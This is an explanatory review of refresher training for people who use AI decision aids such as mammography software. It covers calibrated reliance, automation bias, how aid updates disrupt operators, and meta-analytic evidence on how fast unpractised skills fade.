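# Refresher training for operators of AI decision aids: simulators, live exercises, cost and retained proficiency

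## What it means to be calibrated to a decision aid, and what can fade

An AI decision aid is software that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes or approves the decision. The operator is the person who uses the aid at work and is accountable for the decision, such as a radiologist, a radar operator or someone on shift in a refinery control room. Operators usually qualify on an aid once and then work with it for years, sometimes with long breaks. Refresher training is practice after that first qualification to restore or keep their proficiency. Operators need to be able to judge when to accept the aid's advice and when to overrule it, and to work when the aid fails. How long those abilities last without practice is uncertain, because few researchers have retested operators of AI aids months later. Most of the evidence comes from aviation, process control, driving and medicine,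 and applying it to AI aids is an inference.

### A radiologist and a marked image

Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, is a decision aid for breast screening. It analyses mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). According to the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance file for version 2.1.0 (FDA, 2024), the program marks suspicious spots on the image and gives each a score from 1 to 100. It also links views of the same spot taken from different angles and scores the whole exam from 1 to 10. The radiologist may consult these results before, during or after reading the images, but the label carries a warning against deciding on the software's analysis alone.

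Suppose the program marks a small cluster of calcifications and scores it 82. The radiologist can accept the mark and recall the woman for more tests, or overrule it and judge the cluster benign. If the program marks nothing on the next exam, that is also an output, and accepting it means moving on to the next patient. A radar operator whose screen labels an aircraft hostile faces the same choice, usually with much less time.

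### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the operator acts on the aid's output. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability. Lee and See had argued against treating trust as an intention, because workload, self-confidence and other pressures also shape what people intend and do.

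An operator's trust in an aid may not match their reliance on it. An operator who trusts the aid may have no time to consult it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone may also think little of a system but have to rely on it anyway. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor test of whether an operator is fit to work with an aid.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Training needs a definition based on behavior an instructor can observe, so here a calibrated operator is one who accepts the aid's output as often as the aid is right in that kind of case. Over-reliance is accepting the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

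### One hundred cases

Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases. Each decision has two options, so an operator who overrules a wrong output gets the right answer. Operator A accepts everything. Operator B accepts 85 of the 90 correct outputs and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. Operator C accepts 79 of the correct outputs and 9 of the wrong ones.

| Operator | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Overall agreement | Correct decisions |
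|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 100% | 90 |
| B | 85 of 90 (94%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 88% | 92 |
| C | 79 of 90 (88%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 88% | 80 |

B and C agree with the aid equally often, so a supervisor who saw only their 88% agreement rate could not tell them apart. Yet B can usually tell good advice from bad, while C can't at all and would have done better to copy A. This is why Raees and Papangelis reject both the agreement rate and the rate at which people switch to the aid's answer as measures of appropriate reliance. Both acceptance rates are needed, since *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts reliance as appropriate only if people accept helpful advice and reject unhelpful advice.

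B made only two more correct decisions than A, because B caught seven wrong outputs but rejected five right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the seven were cancers the aid had missed and the five were healthy women recalled for a second look, few radiologists would hesitate to accept the trade.

B's over-reliance figure also rests on ten cases, so one more slip would move it from 30% to 40%. With an aid that is right 99 times in 100, a hundred ordinary cases would contain about one wrong output, too few to estimate a rate. Instructors can avoid this problem by using planted aid errors, which are wrong outputs or missing alerts deliberately put into training cases.

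Agreement can also be coincidence. Suppose B writes down an answer before seeing the aid's. In the 90 cases where the aid is right, B's first answer differs in 15, and B switches to the aid's answer in 10 of those. In the 10 cases where the aid is wrong, B's first answer differs in 8, and B switches in 1. In the other 2, B had already made the same mistake alone. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) counts only cases that begin with a disagreement. By that rule, B's over-reliance is 1 in 8, or 12.5%, and B's under-reliance is 5 in 15, or 33%. Counting all 10 wrong cases and all 90 right ones gave 30% and 6% for the same behaviour, so anyone comparing two studies of reliance should check the denominators first.

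Some data contain no first answer, for example when a radiologist has the aid's marks on screen from the start. For such cases, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes comparing the decisions of people who saw the advice with those of a control group who worked the same cases without it, and inferring acceptance from the difference.

### Kinds of case

The words "in that kind of case" matter in the definition because an aid can be more accurate on some kinds of case than on others. Suppose 80 of the hundred images are sharp and 20 are poor, and the aid is right on 78 of the sharp ones and 12 of the poor ones, which still makes 90. An operator who has learned only "it's right nine times in ten" will be a little too suspicious of the aid on sharp images and will trust it far too much on poor ones. That operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. Trust can be specific to one function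 of a system or to the circumstances of the moment. Lee and See use "resolution" for a related quality, how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability.

Matching the percentages isn't enough by itself, though. An operator who accepted the aid's answer on 12 of the 20 poor images, chosen at random, would get about 10 of the 20 decisions right, against 12 for someone who accepted all 20. An operator who knows where the aid is weak knows where to look harder, but still has to decide each case from the image.

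Calibration in this sense assumes that someone can eventually tell whether the aid's output was correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, accept the idea for well-defined problems but object that researchers now apply it where nobody can tell, because the goals are unsettled or the possible outcomes unknown. Mammography is mostly well defined, although the correct answer is known only later. In ScreenPoint's test set, a biopsy had confirmed each cancer, and most of the normal exams had at least a year of normal follow-up. A plant operator who shuts a unit down early on the aid's advice may never learn whether the shutdown was necessary. The hundred-case arithmetic is much less reliable for decisions like that.

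### Omission and commission errors

Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid gave no alert, and a commission error is following a wrong recommendation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document on medical software, attributes both to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition from research by Mosier and others, in which automation bias is the use of the machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

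A radiologist makes an omission error by missing a visible tumour because the program didn't mark it, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because of a mark, despite what the image shows. The two can overlap. If the program leaves a cancer unmarked and also gives the exam a score of 1, a radiologist who moves on has both missed the cancer for lack of a mark and followed the program's recommendation. The distinction is still useful to whoever writes the training cases, because an operator can question a false mark, but the screen looks normal when a mark is missing.

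### What can fade, and what can change

Unaided skill is the ability to do the task without the aid. Operators need it when the software is down, and also when it is working, because a radiologist who can no longer read a difficult mammogram alone has little basis for judging that the aid's mark is wrong. Skill fades at quite different rates depending on the task.

The mental model is what the operator believes about how the aid works, what it can do and where it fails. Some of it comes from documents. For a closely related class of product, the US regulation in the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires labelling that describes the recommended user training and the situations in which the device may fail, with poor image quality as one example. The rest comes from experience, and experience fades. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues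 (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, model calibration as ordinary memory. Each encounter leaves a trace of the situation, the choice and the outcome. Leaving out a term for random noise, the strength of a memory is

A = log(Σ t⁻ᵈ)

where t is the time since each encounter of that kind and d sets the speed of decay. With d at 0.5, a common choice in this family of models, an aid failure seen one day ago adds 1 to the sum and a failure seen 100 days ago adds 0.1. It would take ten failures of that age to match the one from yesterday. The model forms its expectation of the aid by blending remembered outcomes, with more weight on the stronger memories, so a steady run of fresh successes can drown out an old failure. Lebiere and colleagues built the model for a search task on drone images. Stretching it to operators who have been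 away for months is an inference, if a natural one.

The habit of checking is separate from both. A radiologist may read well unaided and know that the program is less accurate on poor images, yet still fail to check its output late in the day with forty exams left. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for evidence to confirm it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explains such lapses mainly by the demands that other tasks make on the operator's attention.

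One accepted false mark could come from any of these losses, and each calls for a different remedy. An instructor can tell them apart by testing them separately:

- Switch the aid off and score the operator's own readings.
- Ask the operator to predict which cases the aid will get wrong.
- Record whether the operator examined the image before accepting the output.

A fourth problem is that the aid itself may change, even if the operator forgets nothing. Between versions 1.7.2 and 2.1.0 of Transpara, ScreenPoint altered the detection algorithms and added a comparison with the woman's earlier exams, which can adjust the suspicious regions on the current one. A radiologist who remembers the old version perfectly now has an outdated mental model, and repeating the original course would only reinforce it. Updates can disrupt reliance even among people who use the aid every day. The aid's accuracy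 can also change without an update if a clinic buys a new scanner or begins to see different patients.

### Refreshers, simulator sessions and live exercises

The retention interval is the time between the last practice of a skill and the test of it, so one person can have different intervals for different skills. A radiologist who reads with the aid every morning has an interval of a day for aided reading, but perhaps two years for reading without it. The interval for catching a wrong output starts when the radiologist last practised catching one.

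In a simulator session, operators practise on recorded or invented cases, using the aid or a copy of it, away from real operations. In a live exercise, they work with real equipment and colleagues in real surroundings, while trainers stage or supervise the events. AcqNotes' *simulator types* gives the corresponding military terms as "virtual" simulation, in which real people operate simulated systems, and "live" simulation, in which they operate real ones.

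Halldale's *Modernize the System* describes a PC-based tabletop trainer that reproduces the displays, controls and crew stations of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system. Belcher (2021), in *AMCOM offering new PATRIOT training for logistics assistance representatives*, reports on an August course at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, that addressed both fading and change. Support staff, rather than operators, refreshed their troubleshooting skills and learned about the latest changes to the equipment. The table gives illustrative examples for operators.

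| Term | Defence | Medicine | Process control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher | A radar crew practises overruling false "hostile" labels a year after qualifying | A radiologist rereads old mammograms with known outcomes | A shift team practises by hand a start-up that software normally guides |
| Retention interval | Eight months in a desk job between the last drill and the test | Parental leave, from the last reading session to a test on return | The time from the last practised shutdown to the next test |
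| Simulator session | The crew classifies invented aircraft tracks on a tabletop trainer | The radiologist reads archived exams with a copy of the aid, some with planted errors | The operator handles an invented leak on a copy of the control screens |
| Live exercise | The crew tracks real aircraft on agreed routes with its own radar | The reading room works through a staged outage of the aid under supervision | The team runs the plant without its advisory software while a supervisor stands by |

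Live exercises take real equipment and colleagues away from other work, so a training manager will want to know how much live time a simulator can replace. The transfer effectiveness ratio is the number of live training hours saved for each hour in the simulator. If ten simulator hours cut the live training an operator needs from 20 hours to 15, the ratio is 0.5. Those simulator hours save money only if a live hour costs more than twice as much as a simulator hour.

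## Why routine use alone does not keep reliance accurate

An operator's ability to rely on an aid accurately may fade even with daily practice. A good aid is right nearly all the time, and operators learn little about its failures from the cases it gets right.

### Two feedback loops

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops that change how carefully operators check an aid over time. In the positive loop, good advice raises the operator's trust, and the operator puts less effort into checking. Usually nothing bad follows, so the saved effort rewards the operator for checking less. In the negative loop, the operator experiences a failure, trusts the aid less and goes back to checking. Manzey and colleagues expected the negative loop to be much stronger.

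In one experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Whenever a fault occurred, an aid offered a diagnosis, which the student could check against tank levels, flow rates and graphs before confirming the repair. Half the students got a wrong diagnosis on the first fault. Everyone then got either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed this wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (4.5%).

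*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report on the same experiment, says the experimenters had told all 88 students that the aid was imperfect and that they should cross-check every diagnosis. Those nine students erred despite the warning. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than three quarters after one experienced failure, unless "prevent" means "eliminate". However, the comparison is based on only eleven errors in total.

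After the early failure, students' trust ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed high throughout, at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among students who had no early failure. The extra checking therefore outlasted the distrust, at least over the two-hour session. Manzey and colleagues caution that in real work such effects develop over months and years.

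The evidence is weaker for the positive loop, which matters most for routine use. If error-free use reduces checking, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses should have made more errors than those who had seen 5. Among students with no earlier failure, 3 of 22 erred after 20 correct diagnoses and 6 of 22 after 5. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, though the number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect overall. Checking of the necessary readings didn't fall significantly across the session either. In a first experiment with 56 students, people gradually stopped opening readings that were merely useful but kept opening more than 90% of the essential ones, which looks more like efficiency than complacency. They checked too little mainly on the most complex faults, where verifying the diagnosis took extra tests, and mainly with the most highly automated version of the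 aid. Two hours may be too short for the positive loop to take effect, or the loop may be weaker than proposed.

Students who opened the right readings did not always use them. Of the eleven who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong, so a supervisor who checked only the click log would have passed them. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had looked at. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

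The negative loop also depends on the operator noticing the failure. In the simulation, a wrong repair left the alarm red, so students found out within minutes. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the aid did not mark may not find out for a year or more. An operator who has stopped checking is also least likely to notice a failure that would prompt them to start again.

### Fifty trials with a confidence score

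Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied how people learn from individual successes and failures. They recruited 200 people online for 50 trials each. On each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was correct or wrong and got immediate feedback. Every colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, so accepting every answer would give 50% accuracy.

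Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the score. The typical scores below are medians calculated from the distributions they used.

| Condition | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
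| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount an overconfident AI in about nine minutes. At first they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, which is a large improvement by the definition of calibration used for operators.

People did worse in the reversed condition, where 44% were non-learners, meaning that their accuracy over the last 20 trials was no better than 60%, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Learners and non-learners both started out assuming that a higher score meant a better answer. The learners reversed that assumption, while the non-learners came to more or less ignore the score. Few companies would knowingly sell an aid with a reversed score, but an aid can be confidently wrong on one kind of case, such as images from a new scanner. Many operators might not work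 that out from experience alone, even with feedback on every case.

### The learning model, with one update worked by hand

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two moving parts, baseline trust and sensitivity to the score. It turns the AI's reported confidence c into v, the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

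The expression log(c / (1 − c)) is the log-odds of the score. It is zero at 50%, positive above that and negative below. The number b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers v regardless of the score. The number w measures how strongly the person responds to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value, and someone with w = 0 ignores it. A negative w means the person treats a high score as a bad sign.

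After each trial the person learns whether the AI was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0). The prediction error is δ = g − v, and both numbers then move:

new b = b + α_b · δ

new w = w + α_w · δ · log(c / (1 − c))

The α terms are learning rates between 0 and 1. Each person has four, because b and w can change at different rates, and the rate for each can depend on whether the answer was right or wrong.

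Take someone in the overconfident condition, using the group's average values. Baseline trust starts at b = 0.62, and w is about 0.6. The AI reports 90% confidence, which has log-odds of 2.20. The right-hand side is 0.62 + 0.6 × 2.20 = 1.94, which converts to v = 0.87. Then the AI turns out to be wrong, so δ = 0 − 0.87 = −0.87. In this condition the learning rates after a wrong answer are 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w:

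new b = 0.62 − 0.46 × 0.87 = 0.22

new w = 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.87 × 2.20 = 0.50

The person now expects an answer with a 90% score to be right 79% of the time, down from 87%, and an answer with a 50% score to be right 55% of the time, down from 65%.

Suppose the next answer also carries a 90% score and is right. The learning rates after a right answer are 0.29 for b and 0.55 for w, so b rises to 0.28 and w to 0.76. The estimate for a 90% score returns to 87%, so one confident success has cancelled one confident failure, at least for high scores. At a 50% score the estimate is 57%, so some wariness remains. The Berlin students needed about 20 successes to regain their trust, but they were rating an aid that had just failed on its first fault, whereas these people were working with an AI that was wrong every other time.

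In the equations, trust also keeps rising during a long run without failures, however often the aid would fail on cases the operator hasn't met. Whenever the AI is right, δ is positive, so b can only go up, and w goes up as well if the score is above 50%. The steps shrink as v approaches 1. At v = 0.98, another success has a prediction error of only 0.02, so the operator learns almost nothing from it, while a failure would have an error of −0.98. This is a mathematical version of the two loops, although it describes beliefs and not the effort of checking.

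Participants in Li and Steyvers's study did all 50 trials in one session and took no later test of retention. The model's equations have no term for elapsed time, so b and w would be the same after a year's leave as on the last day of work. Lebiere and colleagues' memory model includes decay, but combining the two models would be guesswork without data from people tested months later. Li and Steyvers's participants also could not judge the dots for themselves, whereas a radiologist can judge the image on screen.

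### How long an operator waits for a failure

An AI that is wrong half the time supplies plenty of failures to learn from. Most aids in use supply far fewer. If an aid is wrong in a proportion p of cases, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance of meeting no error in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an aid fails in 1% of cases, about 37% of operators (0.99¹⁰⁰) would handle 100 cases without encountering a failure. For a failure rate p, the number of cases n that gives a 95% chance of at least one failure is log(0.05) / log(1 − p), which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

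| Aid's error rate | Chance of no error in 100 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 20% | Practically zero | 14 |

How long it takes to see 300 cases depends on the job. A radiologist who reads 50 exams a day needs six working days. A plant operator whose aid diagnoses one fault a week would need almost six years, long enough to forget the previous failure.

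These figures are optimistic because they assume the operator learns from every error. If the operator notices only half the errors, the effective rate at p = 1% is 0.5%, and the wait doubles to about 600 cases. The wait also doubles if only half the errors are of the kind the operator needs to learn about, such as those on poor images. Errors may also cluster, perhaps because one scanner is badly adjusted, in which case a few operators see many failures and more see none.

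One failure shows an operator that the aid can be wrong but reveals little about any pattern. If the aid errs in 1% of cases, an operator would have to work through about 630 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least three failures, enough to get some idea of what they have in common. Operators who rely on routine use are therefore slow to develop the part of their mental model that matters when the aid fails. They may also lose what they have learned, since drivers who never encounter a limit of their car's automation tend to forget it.

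This is the argument for planting aid errors in training, as several experiments have done. If an instructor gives each case a one-in-five chance of containing an aid error, an operator has a 95% chance of encountering at least one error in 14 cases, and the same chance of encountering at least three in 30. An operator could encounter more failures in a session of an hour or two than in a year of work.

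### What an inflated error rate can teach

A session with 20% errors also teaches operators a false error rate. Suppose an operator still expects 20% errors at work, where the true rate is 1%, and rejects 200 of the next 1,000 outputs. Only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, so at least 190 of the rejected outputs are correct.

Real operators don't reject outputs at random, and one who has learned the warning signs will do better than that. But the inflated error rate in training distorts even a perfect learner's judgement. Suppose the planted errors look just like real ones, and consider outputs so doubtful-looking that half of them are wrong in training. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 4 to 1 in the training set and by 99 to 1 at work, so the odds that an equally doubtful-looking output is right are 99 ÷ 4, or about 25, times higher at work. Even odds become 25 to 1, a 96% chance of being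 right, yet the operator would still be torn over whether to accept the output. In Li and Steyvers's equation, this operator's b is too low by log(24.75), or 3.2, while w may be just right.

People may overreact to failures even when the failure rate isn't inflated. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research in which users gave visible failures more weight than successes. It also cites a "one bad apple" effect, in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. An operator who uses three aids might distrust all three after a session on one of them.

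How much harm this suspicion does depends on what the operator does next. Looking again at a mammogram with a 4% chance of a wrong reading takes little effort and is probably wise, but overruling the aid because of that chance is usually a mistake. In the Berlin experiment, the students who had seen an early failure checked more of the necessary readings without taking significantly longer to decide. That is encouraging, but the analysis of their checking doesn't show how often they rejected correct diagnoses, so it can't rule out undue distrust.

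An instructor can tell operators that the error rate in the session is artificial and give them the real one. But hearing that the real rate is 1% probably won't outweigh the experience of a 20% rate, given how little a spoken warning helped the Berlin students. A safer design would follow the planted errors with a long run of ordinary cases, and would score operators on the good advice they reject as well as the errors they catch. This recommendation follows from the arithmetic; these experiments did not test it.

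### When an update makes a correct mental model wrong

A new version of the aid can make what operators have learned from experience about its failures out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose aid predicts which patients will return to hospital. The aid is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Her decisions about those patients may get worse even though the new version is more accurate overall.

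Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective. An AI called Marvin, initially right 80% of the time, recommended an answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also pay for a perfect answer, which left them with no net gain or loss. Marvin's errors followed a rule that workers could discover, such as failing on blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some workers. For one group, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only small blue squares, and these workers did better than before. For another group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. These workers earned less than those who got no update, because they had to relearn the rule.

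Before the update, a worker who knows the rule exactly accepts the 80% of objects that Marvin gets right and earns an average of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, all the new errors fall on objects for which the worker has learned to trust Marvin. The worker still accepts 80 of every 100 objects, but Marvin is now right on only 65 of those and wrong on 15, so average earnings fall to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. The outdated mental model is then worse than none, because a worker who had learned nothing and accepted everything would earn 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent.

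Developers can easily produce such updates by accident. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers to predict reoffending, death in hospital and loan default, using 200 examples for the first version and 5,000 for the second. The second version performed better in every pair, but it got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases that the first had got right. A jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is probably larger than most commercial updates, so those figures may be higher than is typical. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues found that this often made the second version somewhat more compatible with the first, with little loss of accuracy.

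Later experiments suggest that users don't reliably notice an update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to match faces in American Civil War photographs with the help of a face-recognition model. Without telling them, the experimenters switched at random between an old model and a much better one. People judged whether the model had changed since the previous trial and were right 48.87% of the time, about the same as chance. They reported a change in 57% of the trials where there was one and in 62% of the trials where there wasn't.

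The better model didn't help people much either. On its own it found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one. People working with it identified 63% of the correct matches in their search results, compared with 56% with the old model, and were no more precise. But each person did only eight trials and had little chance to build a mental model that an update could disrupt, so the study mainly tests whether people notice the update.

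Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a photo-identification site for two weeks. These users knew about a new model and could switch between it and the old one, but the site gave no information about how the two differed. Seven came to prefer the new model. Their explanations conflicted, and some were false. One thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time and the old one merely returned more results. Telling operators that an aid has changed is evidently not enough for them to understand how it changed.

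Trust is also a poor guide to whether users rely on a system appropriately. Zhang and colleagues, as summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), found that users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) found that changing an AI's explanations during an update could affect people's trust and satisfaction without affecting how readily they took its advice. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, a 2025 paper on "update opacity", adds that some users may defer to a new version just because they assume it must be better.

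Performance tends to recover as people relearn the aid, but the recovery in Bansal and colleagues' game relied on frequent errors and instant feedback. Marvin was wrong on 15% of objects, so a player had a 95% chance of seeing an error within 19 objects. The doctor with the 98% accurate aid would need 149 patients for the same chance, and would have to wait a month to learn whether each prediction was right. Her hospital could shorten that wait by running both versions on old cases with known outcomes and picking out those that only the old version got right. She needs to see those cases before she starts using the new version.

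## How fast unpractised skills fade in pooled and laboratory studies

Operators on parental leave or in a temporary desk job see none of the aid's cases. Psychologists began studying how such gaps affect skills in the early 1900s, when a few of them learned to type or juggle, stopped, and tried again months or years later. Researchers have since tested tens of thousands of people on tasks such as balancing, flying, weapons drills and medical procedures. Very little of this work involves decision aids, but it gives a first estimate of how long an operator can go without practice.

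### How to measure a loss

In a retention study, researchers train a group, test it, leave it without practice for a set period and test it again. The loss is the difference between the two scores. One study may count errors and another may measure how far a golf ball stops from the hole, so reviewers who want to combine them convert each loss to a standardised mean difference, d:

d = (mean score after the gap − mean score at the end of training) / standard deviation

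The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores vary from person to person. Suppose a group of radiologists averages 80 correct readings out of 100 at the end of a course and 75 after six months away, with an SD of 10. Then d is −0.5, a loss of half an SD. A loss of one SD would put the average radiologist at about the 16th percentile of the group's end-of-course scores.

A small loss can look large in these units if everyone started with nearly the same score. If the SD had been 5, the same five lost readings would have given a d of −1.

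People also relearn quickly, so a retest restores some of the skill it is supposed to measure. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of older retention research, quotes an estimate that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the trials they had first needed. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt of a retest by more than two feet, then puts all the others within six inches of the hole. The golfer's average looks fine, but only the first putt shows how much skill was retained.

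The same would happen with an operator's retest. Suppose an operator returning from leave works through 20 planted aid errors, missing three of the first five and catching the other 15. The overall score is 85%, but the score on the first five, which at work would have involved real patients or aircraft, is only 40%.

*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, a 2024 study, trained 150 people on four tasks, including two air traffic control simulations, and retested them after a month. Different ways of measuring and analysing the same kind of data led to biased conclusions about decay, especially when relearning was involved.

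Speed and accuracy need separate scores too. A radiologist returning from leave may read more slowly but just as accurately, and a combined score would hide that difference. In the studies that reported both, Tatel found a correlation of only 0.16 between loss of speed and loss of accuracy.

### The pooled estimate

Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, pooled 1,344 effect sizes, each one group's d, from 457 reports. They fitted separate straight lines to predict loss from the length of the gap for measures of accuracy, speed and a mixture of the two. They then compared the losses with how much people had gained in training. The table gives their main results. It also gives the size of the initial gain and the time to lose all of it, both from Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the same work.

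| Measure | Initial gain (SD) | Added loss per month (SD) | Half the gain lost | All the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.49 | 0.08 | 6.5 months | Just over 15 months |
| Speed | 1.89 | 0.06 | 13 months | Just over 27 months |
| Mixed | 2.47 | 0.06 | 11 months | Just over 30 months |

The monthly rates of loss, 0.08 for accuracy and 0.06 for speed, do not differ significantly. Accuracy has a much shorter half-loss time, but much of that difference arises because accuracy improved less during training. The gains are hard to compare because more than 80% of the mixed measures came from medical and dental tasks, and a third of the accuracy measures came from artificial laboratory tasks.

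The estimates for long gaps also come from few studies. Only 29 of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main dataset were longer than six months, and 44% were shorter than a week. The length of the gap explained about 14% of the variation between studies in accuracy loss and 5% of the variation in speed loss, so two groups with the same gap could lose very different amounts of accuracy or speed.

The true losses may be larger than the pooled estimates. In 378 of the 1,352 effect sizes in the dissertation, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of these gains followed gaps of a week or less, when the retest may have served as extra practice, but 122 followed longer gaps. Tatel used the first retention trial wherever a study reported it, but many studies reported only an average over several trials. Some people probably also used the skill during the gap without the researchers knowing.

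### What changes the rate

Tatel and Ackerman name four features of a task or study that may go with faster or slower skill loss: the type of task, its complexity, occasional chances to perform it, and the instructions people received.

In Tatel's dissertation, accuracy on artificial laboratory tasks fell 0.11 SD a month faster than accuracy on real-world tasks, so the overall rate of 0.08 SD a month probably overstates the loss in real jobs. Tatel found no convincing difference between medical, military and sports tasks. People also tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones, most clearly on the mixed measures. But real-world tasks were more complex than laboratory ones, so it is unclear from the data which of the two features matters.

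Occasional use slowed the loss of accuracy by 0.06 SD a month (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.11), a large effect compared with the average loss of 0.08. "Use" includes an earlier retention test, so testing operators may help to preserve the skill. Occasional use had no clear benefit for speed.

Accuracy fell faster when researchers had asked people to be quick, or both quick and accurate, than when they had asked for accuracy alone. This difference may have little to do with forgetting. Tatel suspects that people changed how they traded speed against accuracy between the two tests. An operator told to clear a backlog might make a similar change.

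### Skills with a motor component

All these figures describe skills that involve physical movement. Tatel excluded multiple-choice tests, spoken descriptions of a procedure, and tasks such as visual search. A radiologist deciding whether the program has marked a harmless spot is doing something much closer to visual search than to stitching a wound, so applying the 0.08 figure to judging an aid's advice is an inference. Applying it to some unaided skills, such as starting up a plant by hand, is less of a stretch.

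Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) also included mental tasks in their older meta-analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*. They collected 189 data points from 53 articles, dropped 11 outliers, and grouped the rest by length of gap instead of fitting a line. Tatel later applied their method to motor skills alone, using studies published up to 1998. The table shows the average loss in SDs, with the number of data points in brackets.

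| Gap | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel's rerun, accuracy of motor skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

The two columns differ most in the first week, when people in the older review had lost a full SD while people in the rerun had lost almost nothing. The most likely explanation is the choice of tasks. Arthur and colleagues included studies in which people memorised nonsense syllables, and they found larger losses on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75) across all gaps. Tatel's use of first trials can't explain the difference, because it should have made the losses in the rerun larger.

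Neither column shows how a single skill fades over time. In the older review, people seem to have lost more after a week than after two months, which makes sense only if the groups of studies used different tasks. The averages for the longest gaps come from only a few data points. For gaps of more than a year, Arthur and colleagues report a loss of 1.27 SD in their table of results but 1.4 SD in their abstract and discussion. They wrongly say the larger figure means that the average participant performed at less than 92% of their earlier level. A d of −1.4 means that about 92% of the group had scored higher before the gap than the average person did after it.

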